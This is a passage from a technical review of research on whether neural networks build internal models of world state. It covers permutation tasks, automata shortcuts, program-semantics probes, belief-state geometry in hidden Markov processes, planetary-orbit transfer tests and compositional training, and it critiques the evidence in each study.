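The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring moves before computing the order of the objects. For any objects x, y and z, R followed by S turns xyz into zyx, and R followed by R turns xyz into yzx. These two results are also moves, and combining them turns xyz into yxz. Applied to ABC, that gives BAC. Two rounds cover four moves, and each further round doubles that number, so seven rounds can cover 128.

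The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. S is one swap and R has the same effect as two, so the list amounts to seven swaps. An odd number of swaps can turn ABC only into ACB, BAC or CBA, which rules out half of the six possible orders. This step is easy because the sequence of the moves doesn't matter. The network then chooses among the remaining three by combining moves in rounds.

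With three objects, a network could skip the rounds. S followed by R has the same effect as a backward rotation followed by S, so a rotation counts backwards if an odd number of S moves came before it. The three rotations in the list count as +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1, or 2 modulo 3. Two rotations and one S move turn ABC into BAC. The number of layers this takes doesn't depend on the length of the list.

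Li and colleagues found signs of the associative and parity-associative algorithms in their models, but none of the move-by-move method or the counting method.

### Telling the methods apart

The main test used two lists that differed only in their first move. The team ran the model on one list and, at a chosen layer, replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the other list. If the answer changed to match the other list, the replaced positions still held the relevant information about the first move. In the associative algorithm, this information moves to later positions, about twice as far each round. Consistent with this, the team had to replace roughly exponentially longer stretches at deeper layers to change the answer.

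Some models also had a middle region where the replacement corrected part of the answer but left its parity wrong. These models had apparently already computed the parity, at around layers 3 to 5, and were still computing the rest. When the two lists led to orders with the same parity, the region disappeared, as the parity-associative algorithm predicts.

Probes divided the models in the same way. In the parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, well before it could read the order. In the associative models, it could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. Some attention heads in the parity-associative models attended almost entirely to odd moves. The highest score for how consistently a head favours such moves was 90 per cent in a parity-associative model for three objects and 3 per cent in an associative one.

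These tests agree, which is good evidence that the models combine moves in rounds. Li and colleagues caution that a model using a given algorithm must show its patterns, but other computations might produce them too. They also did not work out exactly how the parity-associative models compute the rest of the answer, but suspect a fragile method that may depend on memorised cases.

A probe for the order of the objects could easily mislead here. After three rounds, the activations at move 50 hold the combined effect of moves 43 to 50, which isn't enough to determine the order. The probe would fail even though the computation so far is correct.

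Both kinds of model were accurate on lists up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than the parity-associative ones, which still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong. The sequence of training examples alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Training a model on parity first reliably produced the parity-associative kind.

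Li and colleagues also wrote the three-object task in English, with instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3". A Pythia model already trained on ordinary text showed the parity-associative pattern and computed the order in unusually early layers. One trained from random weights also seemed to combine moves in rounds, but without computing the parity first.

### Where shortcuts come from and where they break

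*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) had proved that the doubling trick works for any finite automaton, with the number of layers growing only with the logarithm of the input's length. However, the width of the layers grows with the number of states. The 120 possible orders of five objects are few enough, but Othello and chess have too many states for the construction to be useful, so it does not explain how eight layers process sixty Othello moves.

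Liu and colleagues showed that, for many automata, a transformer does not need more layers for longer inputs, because it can break the automaton down into counters and simple memories and compute each part in parallel. Five-object shuffles are an exception, unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

A robot on a line of cells with a wall at each end illustrates such shortcuts. Moves into a wall have no effect, so subtracting the left moves from the right moves can give the wrong position. The network can instead find the last time the robot was at a wall and count only the moves since then. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for this, and they found attention heads in trained networks that pick out the most recent contact with a wall.

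Researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. Individual runs varied a lot, and some got worse as training continued.

The shortcuts failed on unusual inputs. In one task, the network read a string of 0s and 1s and had to say whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the one-half used in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counts the 1s and has memorised which counts are even. In a random string of 100 digits, the count is between 35 and 65 about 99.8 per cent of the time, so training would have included almost no strings with a count of 80. The real state has only two values, odd and even, and both are common in training. If they are right, the network fails because it computes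 the count first, much like the network with two tallies in the modulo-3 example, and was trained on only part of the count's range.

The transformer's accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, whereas an LSTM's remained perfect. The transformer could match the LSTM after Liu and colleagues trained it to output each intermediate state and made its attention favour recent tokens, so that it could work one step at a time.

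### Writing the state down

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of models that write down their intermediate states. The hardest task has 60 states, the even permutations of five objects. At each step, the model only has to combine the last state it wrote with the next move.

There are 3,600 pairs of state and move, and 60 of them lead to any given new state. Zhang and colleagues matched 90 per cent of the neurons in the last MLP to a state that the neuron helps to produce. They then compared the sets of active neurons for different prompts. The sets were nearly identical for prompts that led to the same state and had almost nothing in common for prompts that led to different states. They call these measures compression and distinction. Unlike the taxi-route tests of the same names, these measures compare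 activations at a single step, not continuations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has recovered the automaton. The neuron scores are weak support for this, because the new state is also the next token. Neurons in the last layer that raise a token's score will be active whenever the model is about to write that token.

Their experiment with false entries is more informative. When they replaced the last written state with a wrong one, the model's next state was correct only 1.7 per cent of the time. Mistakes in earlier entries made almost no difference. Applying the same move to two different orders always produces two different results, so a model that correctly applied the move to the false entry would give a wrong answer. The model therefore seems to rely on the last state written in the text. Training on lists with such mistakes raised its accuracy to 89.6 per cent, possibly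 because it learned to recover the true state from its own earlier activations.

Writing down the states did not make the model reliable on lists longer than those it was trained on. After training on lists of up to 20 moves, it got every state right in 99 per cent of lists with 20 moves, 53 per cent with 23, 9 per cent with 25 and none with 30. The rule for a single step is the same at any length, so the model was probably losing its place in the list.

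### Does the network trace the program, or does the probe?

A computer program is also a list of changes to a state. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has five commands and no loops. Each of their 500,000 training texts contains five pairs of grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 commands that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict these texts, and it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of 10,000 new sets of grids.

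The texts never show the grid halfway through a program. To test whether the network tracks this intermediate state, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations as it wrote each command. They trained probes to read the direction the robot faces, its position relative to the start, and whether it is facing an obstacle. The combined score was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for one with two.

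These scores might instead arise because the activations contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe has learned to run the program itself. Hewitt and Liang's random-label control would not detect this. No rule connects random labels to the commands, so a probe that can run programs would do no better on them than one that cannot.

Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and the activations but changed what the commands mean:

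| Command | Original meaning | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move forward | move forward | turn left |

Suppose the robot starts facing north and the program is turnRight, move, move. With the original meanings, it ends two squares to the east, facing east. With the flipped meanings, it ends two squares to the west, facing west. With the adversarial meanings, it moves one square north and then turns left twice, so it ends facing south.

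For each set of meanings, they computed where the robot would be after every command and trained new probes to read that from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn any of the three sets about equally well. If they held the robot's real position and direction, the original meanings should be easier to learn.

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
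|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings scored highest with every probe. We should expect the flipped meanings to score almost as high, because flipping only mirrors the robot's path unless an obstacle gets in the way, and a probe can easily swap left and right. The gap between the original and adversarial meanings was smallest for the largest probe, which can do more of the computation itself.

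The control also corrected a misleading result from about a fifth of the way through training, when the network responded to every problem with nine pickMarker commands. The probes scored well because these programs were easy to follow, but they scored equally well with the flipped meanings. The gap between the scores for the original and flipped meanings grew in the second half of training, as the network began to write correct programs.

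This is a much better control than random labels, but the sets of meanings are not equally difficult. Four of the five commands turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, compared with two under the original ones, so its direction is probably harder to work out from the list. The prompt also includes the finished grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings only. A probe could do better on the original meanings by finding a copy of the finished grid in the activations, especially near the end of a program. Comparing the gap at the beginning and end of programs would help check this.

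The probes could also predict the robot's state one or two commands ahead, and Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the network represents what it is going to write. But assuming that the robot's current state would not change worked almost as well as the largest probe for two commands ahead (75.6 against 77.3) and better for one command ahead (83.9 against 79.2). The finished grids could help the probes here too, so the evidence for planning is weak.

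The network probably represents something about the robot beyond the list of commands, though the gaps don't measure how much. The experiment changed the probe's labels but not the network's activations, so it doesn't show whether the network uses this information to choose commands.

### When the correct state is a probability

Anyone who knows the starting grid and the commands can work out exactly where the robot is. In a *hidden Markov process*, an observer often can't work out the exact state, because the process moves at random between hidden states and the observer sees only the token emitted at each step. The observer can at best have a belief state, which gives a probability to each hidden state.

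Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example. A process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Call its hidden states Z (a 0 comes next), O (a 1 comes next) and R (a random digit comes next). An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Then a 1 appears:

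| State before | Belief | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | O |
| O | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | R |
| R | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Z |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing by this total gives the new belief, which is 2/3 for R, 1/3 for Z and 0 for O. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of chances of emitting token x and moving from one state to another, then

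η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total.

If a 0 comes next, the same calculation gives 1/2 for O and 1/2 for Z. The chance that the following digit is a 1 is now 1/2, as it was before the observer had seen anything. But the two beliefs are different, and they lead to different predictions if the next digit is a 0. After "100", the process must be in O and a 1 is certain to follow, while after a single 0 with nothing before it, the chance of a 1 is 2/3.

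The ground truth for the network is therefore the belief rather than the hidden state. After "10", the process is in either O or Z, and the network should give each a probability of 1/2; being certain of O is wrong even when the process is in O. We therefore have to score a network against an ideal observer, who also makes mistakes about the hidden state, and a same-state test has to compare histories that lead to the same belief. This distinction doesn't matter in Othello or on the taxi routes, where the moves determine the state and the belief puts all its probability on it.

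### The shape of a belief

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that follow from all possible strings of tokens form a fractal, so the prediction that the network represents them is unusually specific. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream to the three probabilities closely reproduced the fractal.

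A regression on 64 numbers might produce an impressive picture by accident, so the team fitted it on only a fifth of the inputs. It worked about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

In Mess3, however, beliefs that are far apart also give very different next-token probabilities, so a network could produce much the same picture by representing only its next prediction. A second process helps separate these two possibilities. It emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the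 true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for), but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the network represents histories differently when they lead to different predictions about later tokens, even if they give the same probabilities for the next one.

Shai and colleagues could recover these 36 beliefs only by combining the activations from all layers. They point out that the last layer can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly, so good predictions don't require a linear representation. Their experiments did not test whether the trained networks use the beliefs or how the networks update them.

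The formula for updating a belief works through the tokens in order, whereas an attention layer handles them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer deals with this on Mess3. Its attention layer starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, π, and adds a separate correction for each token so far:

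π + Σₛ [Pr(state now | token s) − π]

The correction for a token shrinks the further back it is. In one of the processes, its weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, so a token three places back counts for about a sixth as much as the current one. The sum of these corrections only approximates the true beliefs because it ignores interactions between tokens. It also forms a fractal, but one visibly different from that of the true beliefs. The MLP then turns the sum into a close match for the true beliefs. As with the shuffles, the intermediate activations follow a regular pattern that differs from the true state, and someone who examined only those activations would underestimate how well the network represents that state.

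### Beliefs in natural-looking text

These processes have at most five hidden states and three tokens. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable of this kind in English text. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict the documents without any information about the directions.

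An ideal observer who knew the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities named the current direction correctly 76.2 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the new network identified it correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, and matched the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

Most of that fit has little to do with the ring. Jerpelea trained another network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the original documents, its R² was 0.41. A network can evidently achieve most of the fit by recognising the traces each direction leaves in the text. The remaining 0.08 probably comes from learning which directions follow which. In support of this, the two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

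Jerpelea next tested whether the network arranges the eight directions in a ring. Its average activations for each direction did form a ring in the right order, but this could have been a side effect of memory. Just after a change, the activations still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so each direction's average moves towards those of its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two main dimensions.

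A more specific search found a weaker ring. A circle in the correct order accounted for 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. Even a typical wrong order accounts for about 29 per cent, because eight averages can vary in seven dimensions and a circle covers two. The correct order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders and did not stand out in the control networks, so the effect seems real but modest.

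### Reading a belief and using it

General-purpose models can predict new hidden Markov processes from sequences in a prompt. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested 12 such models on sequences from 75 processes. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe with enough dimensions could recover the ideal belief almost perfectly from the second layer onwards.

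To test whether the model uses the belief, the team took pairs of sequences that lead to different beliefs. They ran the model on one sequence and changed its activations just enough for the probe to read the other belief. In most layers where the probe could read the belief well, the model's prediction shifted to match. The exceptions were the first three layers when the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were unreliable. There, even replacing the whole activation vector at the last position did not have the expected effect, possibly because later layers can still look up the earlier tokens.

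The smaller OLMo-2-1B is a clearer example of a belief that does not lead to the right answer. The probe recovered the ideal belief well, but none of the edits produced the prediction that belief implies, even when they replaced the whole vector with one from another sequence. Late in the network, replacing the whole vector should produce the model's own answer to that other sequence, so the failure suggests that the model's ordinary answers don't follow from the belief either. Consistent with this, OLMo-2-1B predicted these sequences poorly.

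Dai and colleagues also tested simpler summaries of the sequence. A summary of only the latest token was easy to read from Qwen, but when the hidden state changed slowly, editing that summary had almost no effect on the predictions. Editing a summary of the last few tokens had a strong effect. They conclude that the models approximate the belief from a limited stretch of recent tokens instead of carrying out the full update. This fits the fading corrections that Piotrowski and colleagues found. The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because a summary of recent tokens and the true belief often contain nearly the same information, so editing one also changes the other.

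The ideal belief is also a demanding standard here, because it assumes the observer knows the rules of the process. A model that sees the process for the first time has to infer the rules from the prompt. Early in a sequence, even a perfect reasoner in that position would hold a different belief, which would be correct given the evidence so far.

Nobody can compute the ideal belief for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead looks for the shape of such a belief, by searching large models for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Such a shape can also arise without any mixture of probabilities, when each feature covers a different range of one ordinary variable. In that case, the best single feature should predict as well as the position within the shape.

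## Planetary orbits and small algebraic worlds: does the structure carry over to new questions?

Most of the tests so far examine a network on its original task. But a person who can follow an Othello game from its list of moves can also say which player has more discs, without further lessons. If a network's internal state is as useful, the network should need only a few examples to learn to answer a new question about the game.

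Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, taking their main example from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also answered other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. The team tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned something like Newton's law.

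### Learning from very small datasets

The test examines a network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some answers over others when many fit the data. In the simplest version, the researchers randomly label each state 0 or 1 and pick 100 inputs with their labels. They *fine-tune* a copy of the network on these examples, meaning they continue its training on the new task, and record its answers for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels.

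The labels mean nothing, and a small dataset may leave out many states, so there is often no right answer for an individual input. The pattern across the copies is still informative. If the network learns in terms of the true states, two inputs in the same state should get the same answer from every copy. Two inputs in different states should agree only about half the time, by chance. The two measures are

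R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)) | φ(x_i) = φ(x_j) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)) | φ(x_i) ≠ φ(x_j) ]

Here m_D(x) is the network's answer for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) is the true state. The function 1(…) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and D-IB measures how often it gives different answers to two inputs with different states.

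Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are in state A, that x₃ and x₄ are in state B, and that a network wrongly treats x₄ as if it were in state A. Two states allow four sets of labels:

| Labels | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers for x₁ and x₂ agree in all four rows, and those for x₃ and x₄ agree in two, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. For pairs of inputs in different states, x₃ agrees with x₁ and x₂ in two rows each, and x₄ agrees with them in all four. That makes 12 agreements and 4 disagreements, so D-IB is 4/16, or 0.25. A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect on both measures.

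Neither measure is enough alone, as with compression and recall on the taxi routes. A model that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses randomly gets a perfect D-IB.

### Othello and a line of five positions

The team applied these measures to five kinds of network trained on Othello and on a simpler task, in which an object moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The networks learned to predict the next move. Their top prediction was always legal on the line and at least 99.2 per cent of the time in Othello. These are the scores for three of the five, next to those of untrained networks fine-tuned on the same labels:

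| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN, trained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks have only a weak bias towards the true states. That is a fair conclusion about the transformer on the line task, where it had the lowest scores of the five trained networks even though the state is just a number from 1 to 5.

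The Othello scores are hard to interpret because the untrained transformer does at least as well as the trained one. The team also fine-tuned the networks on three real questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. The trained transformer answered 95.6, 96.5 and 99.6 per cent correctly, compared with 75.4, 85.5 and 96.7 per cent for the untrained one. Training on Othello helped with new questions about the board, although the two measures did not show this benefit.

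The paper reports that the measures correlate strongly with accuracy on these questions and that networks with a better bias transfer better, but it gives the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, using the paper's summary ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), the correlations are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Their sizes match the published figures, but the negative signs mean that networks with better ratios did worse on the new questions. The untrained RNN, which has an extreme ratio of about 23, accounts for part of this, but all three correlations remain negative without it. Low scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that a network can't reuse its Othello board.

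The team also tested whether the networks group states by their legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, the incorrect boards it produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. They then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the trained transformer in Othello, D-IB was 0.46 for the same-move pairs and 0.63 for the others. On both tasks, D-IB was lower for the same-move pairs in all five networks.

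A network that simply confuses neighbouring positions on the line would also show this gap. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too. Even a real tendency to group by legal moves does not necessarily mean that the network fails to represent the state, since Beckmann and colleagues found such grouping alongside an accurate street map.

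### Accurate orbits and nonsensical laws

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. They divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin, covering 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun in each direction. On new systems, the transformer's squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

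The state here consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple linear functions of this state. Because the answers are now numbers, they measured how close a pair of answers was on average:

Î(x_i, x_j) = −E_D[ (m_D(x_i) − m_D(x_j))² ]

This matched poorly with the value for an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

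They next fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The predicted forces were poor. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its answers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The search found these formulas in five samples:

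| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers in every sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples were random selections of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network, which computes the same function every time, produced all the answers. The changing formulas show that no short formula fits its answers, but not that it applies several laws. The second formula is almost constant, at about 0.54, because no planet's mass exceeded 0.001.

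The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but light and heavy planets follow nearly the same orbit, so the network could infer a planet's mass only from two labelled points that the team added for each test system. This disadvantage can't fully explain the network's wrong force formula, though. In another experiment the two bodies had similar masses, which should be possible to work out from their motion, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/e^r).

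The team also gave the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. Each model received a planet's whole trajectory and the force at 10 of 450 points, with no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training data. The models may have failed to recognise the numbers as forces, so this is weak evidence about whether they can apply the law.

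### Missing structure or unused structure?

A network can fail after fine-tuning because it never had the necessary structure, because it did not use it, or because fine-tuning destroyed it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for the last explanation. They repeated the orbit experiment and tried to recover the force both with and without changing the network. The table gives the average percentage error and the correlation with the true force on 50 test sets outside the range of the training data:

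| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers. The neurons that changed most became worse at tracking speed and distance, but they tracked the star's mass as well as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could fit the data without using much of the physics it had learned.

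This explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the nonsensical formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the data behind those formulas covered stars whose masses varied tenfold.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova. The networks predicted the explosion badly, and a linear probe for its energy had an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, presumably because the network learned the energy from the new labels.

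The frozen network contains a lot of information about the force, but the evidence for Newton's law is weak. The best formula from the frozen network's probe contains a 0.1/r² term and a leftover sine term, and two simpler candidates have no 1/r² term. The probe also did badly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and its estimate of the force's strength at Uranus was off by about 70 per cent. An untrained network would have been a useful control, and nobody edited the activations to test whether the orbit predictions depend on the force information.

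The two sets of results are compatible. If Newton's law had been the easiest way for the network to learn about forces, fine-tuning should have built on the force information instead of overwriting it. So the network probably represents something close to the force but does not rely on it when learning a new task. This is still a failure of transfer, but it is different from lacking the structure altogether.

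### Ellipses can be a correct state too

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original training set-up. Cutting space into 7,000 bins gives each bin a random vector at the start, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the checkpoint that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit ended up in four blurred clumps. In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, the error of the map (1 − R²) was roughly

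0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances, and therefore can't compute gravity. The poor map may make forces harder to learn, but it doesn't show that the network can't learn them. R² measures only how well a linear function can recover positions from the token vectors. Later layers can process each token in other ways, and the network could hardly have predicted orbits so precisely without accurate positions.

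They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the training inputs fixed this, and the networks then predicted orbits better than ones that used bins. What linear probes found in them depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
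|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Networks that saw more positions made better predictions, so the Newtonian network predicted less accurately, even though the force was easier to read from it.

The Newtonian label rests on less than it seems. For short time steps, a planet's acceleration is approximately

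(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

where Δt is the length of a step. This is a linear function of the network's two inputs and its correct output, so accurate predictions may be enough to make the force's two components readable. It would not explain why the force's overall strength is also readable. The star's mass was the same in every system, however, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations or test the networks on new tasks.

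The Keplerian network may represent the state too. If the star is fixed, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's velocity, the force on it and its whole future, so they describe the same state in a different way. A probe for the force alone would have missed this description. The transfer tests of Vafa and colleagues have an advantage here because they don't depend on how a network describes the state.

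Better internal structure seems to help with later training in at least one puzzle. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some of which also had to predict the state of the cube. They then trained all the networks further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. The more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a network before this stage, the more the network improved, especially on harder cubes. The networks may have learned other useful things from the additional task, so the readable state may not be what caused the improvement.

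### Inferring a move from its opposite

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (September 2026), Detkov and Thomson tested transfer in worlds small enough to control completely. Each world has states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. The actions obey a rule that the network never sees. Detkov and Thomson removed some transitions that can be deduced from this rule and the remaining transitions.

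In a simple example, four states numbered 0 to 3 form a circle. Action R moves one step forward and L one step back. The training data include the transition from 2 to 1 by L but not the one from 1 to 2 by R. Someone who has noticed from other examples that R always undoes L can infer the missing transition. The real experiments used 1,024 states, which the actions connected at random, so transitions could not be inferred from the state numbers. The researchers withheld a tenth of one action's transitions.

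They compared two ways of training on the same paths. Suppose a path starts at 2 and applies L twice, passing through 1 and ending at 0. In *next-state training*, the network predicts 1 from "2 L" and then 0 from "2 L 1 L". In *compositional training*, the second input is "2 L L", so the network has to work out the state in the middle. All the tests used a single action. These are the average accuracies on withheld transitions for four architectures:

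| Rule | Next-state | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse: R undoes L | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Commutative: the order of two actions doesn't matter | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| Composition: A then B equals C | 0.1% | 88.8% |
| Periodic: A four times returns to the start | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Copy: A and B do the same thing | 100% | 100% |

On the first three rules, networks average 96 per cent with compositional training and less than 1 per cent with next-state training. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer next-state training made no difference. In 64 per cent of their errors, next-state networks gave the destination of another action from the same state, as if every rule were the copy rule.

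Even with compositional training, the transformer was slow to learn the rule. It fitted all the training transitions of the inverse world within 1,200 steps but needed about 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right.

### Why hiding a state helps

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a linear network that showed the same pattern of successes and failures. The network stores a vector x_s for each state s and a matrix M_a for each action a. Its prediction after one action is U M_a x_s, where the matrix U turns the result of M_a x_s into scores.

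When the middle state is hidden, the network's prediction after two actions is U M_b M_a x_s. The network also learns to predict the second step alone, starting from the middle state a(s), which gives U M_b x_a(s). Both predictions must give the same answer, which encourages M_a x_s to equal x_a(s), meaning that applying an action to a state's vector gives the next state's vector.

Suppose this holds exactly for the training transitions. Many training paths go out by L and back by R, so M_R M_L x_u = x_u for their starting states u. There are 1,024 states but only 32 dimensions, so these vectors almost certainly span the whole space, and M_R M_L must be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. In the small example, the training transition from 2 to 1 gives x₁ = M_L x₂. Then

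M_R x₁ = M_R M_L x₂ = x₂

which is the withheld answer.

Next-state training depends only on the one-step predictions U M_a x_s. Replacing every M_a with G M_a and U with U G⁻¹, where G is any invertible matrix, leaves these predictions unchanged. But M_R M_L then becomes G M_R G M_L, which is generally no longer the identity. Matrices that break the rule M_R M_L = I can therefore fit the training data as well as matrices that obey it.

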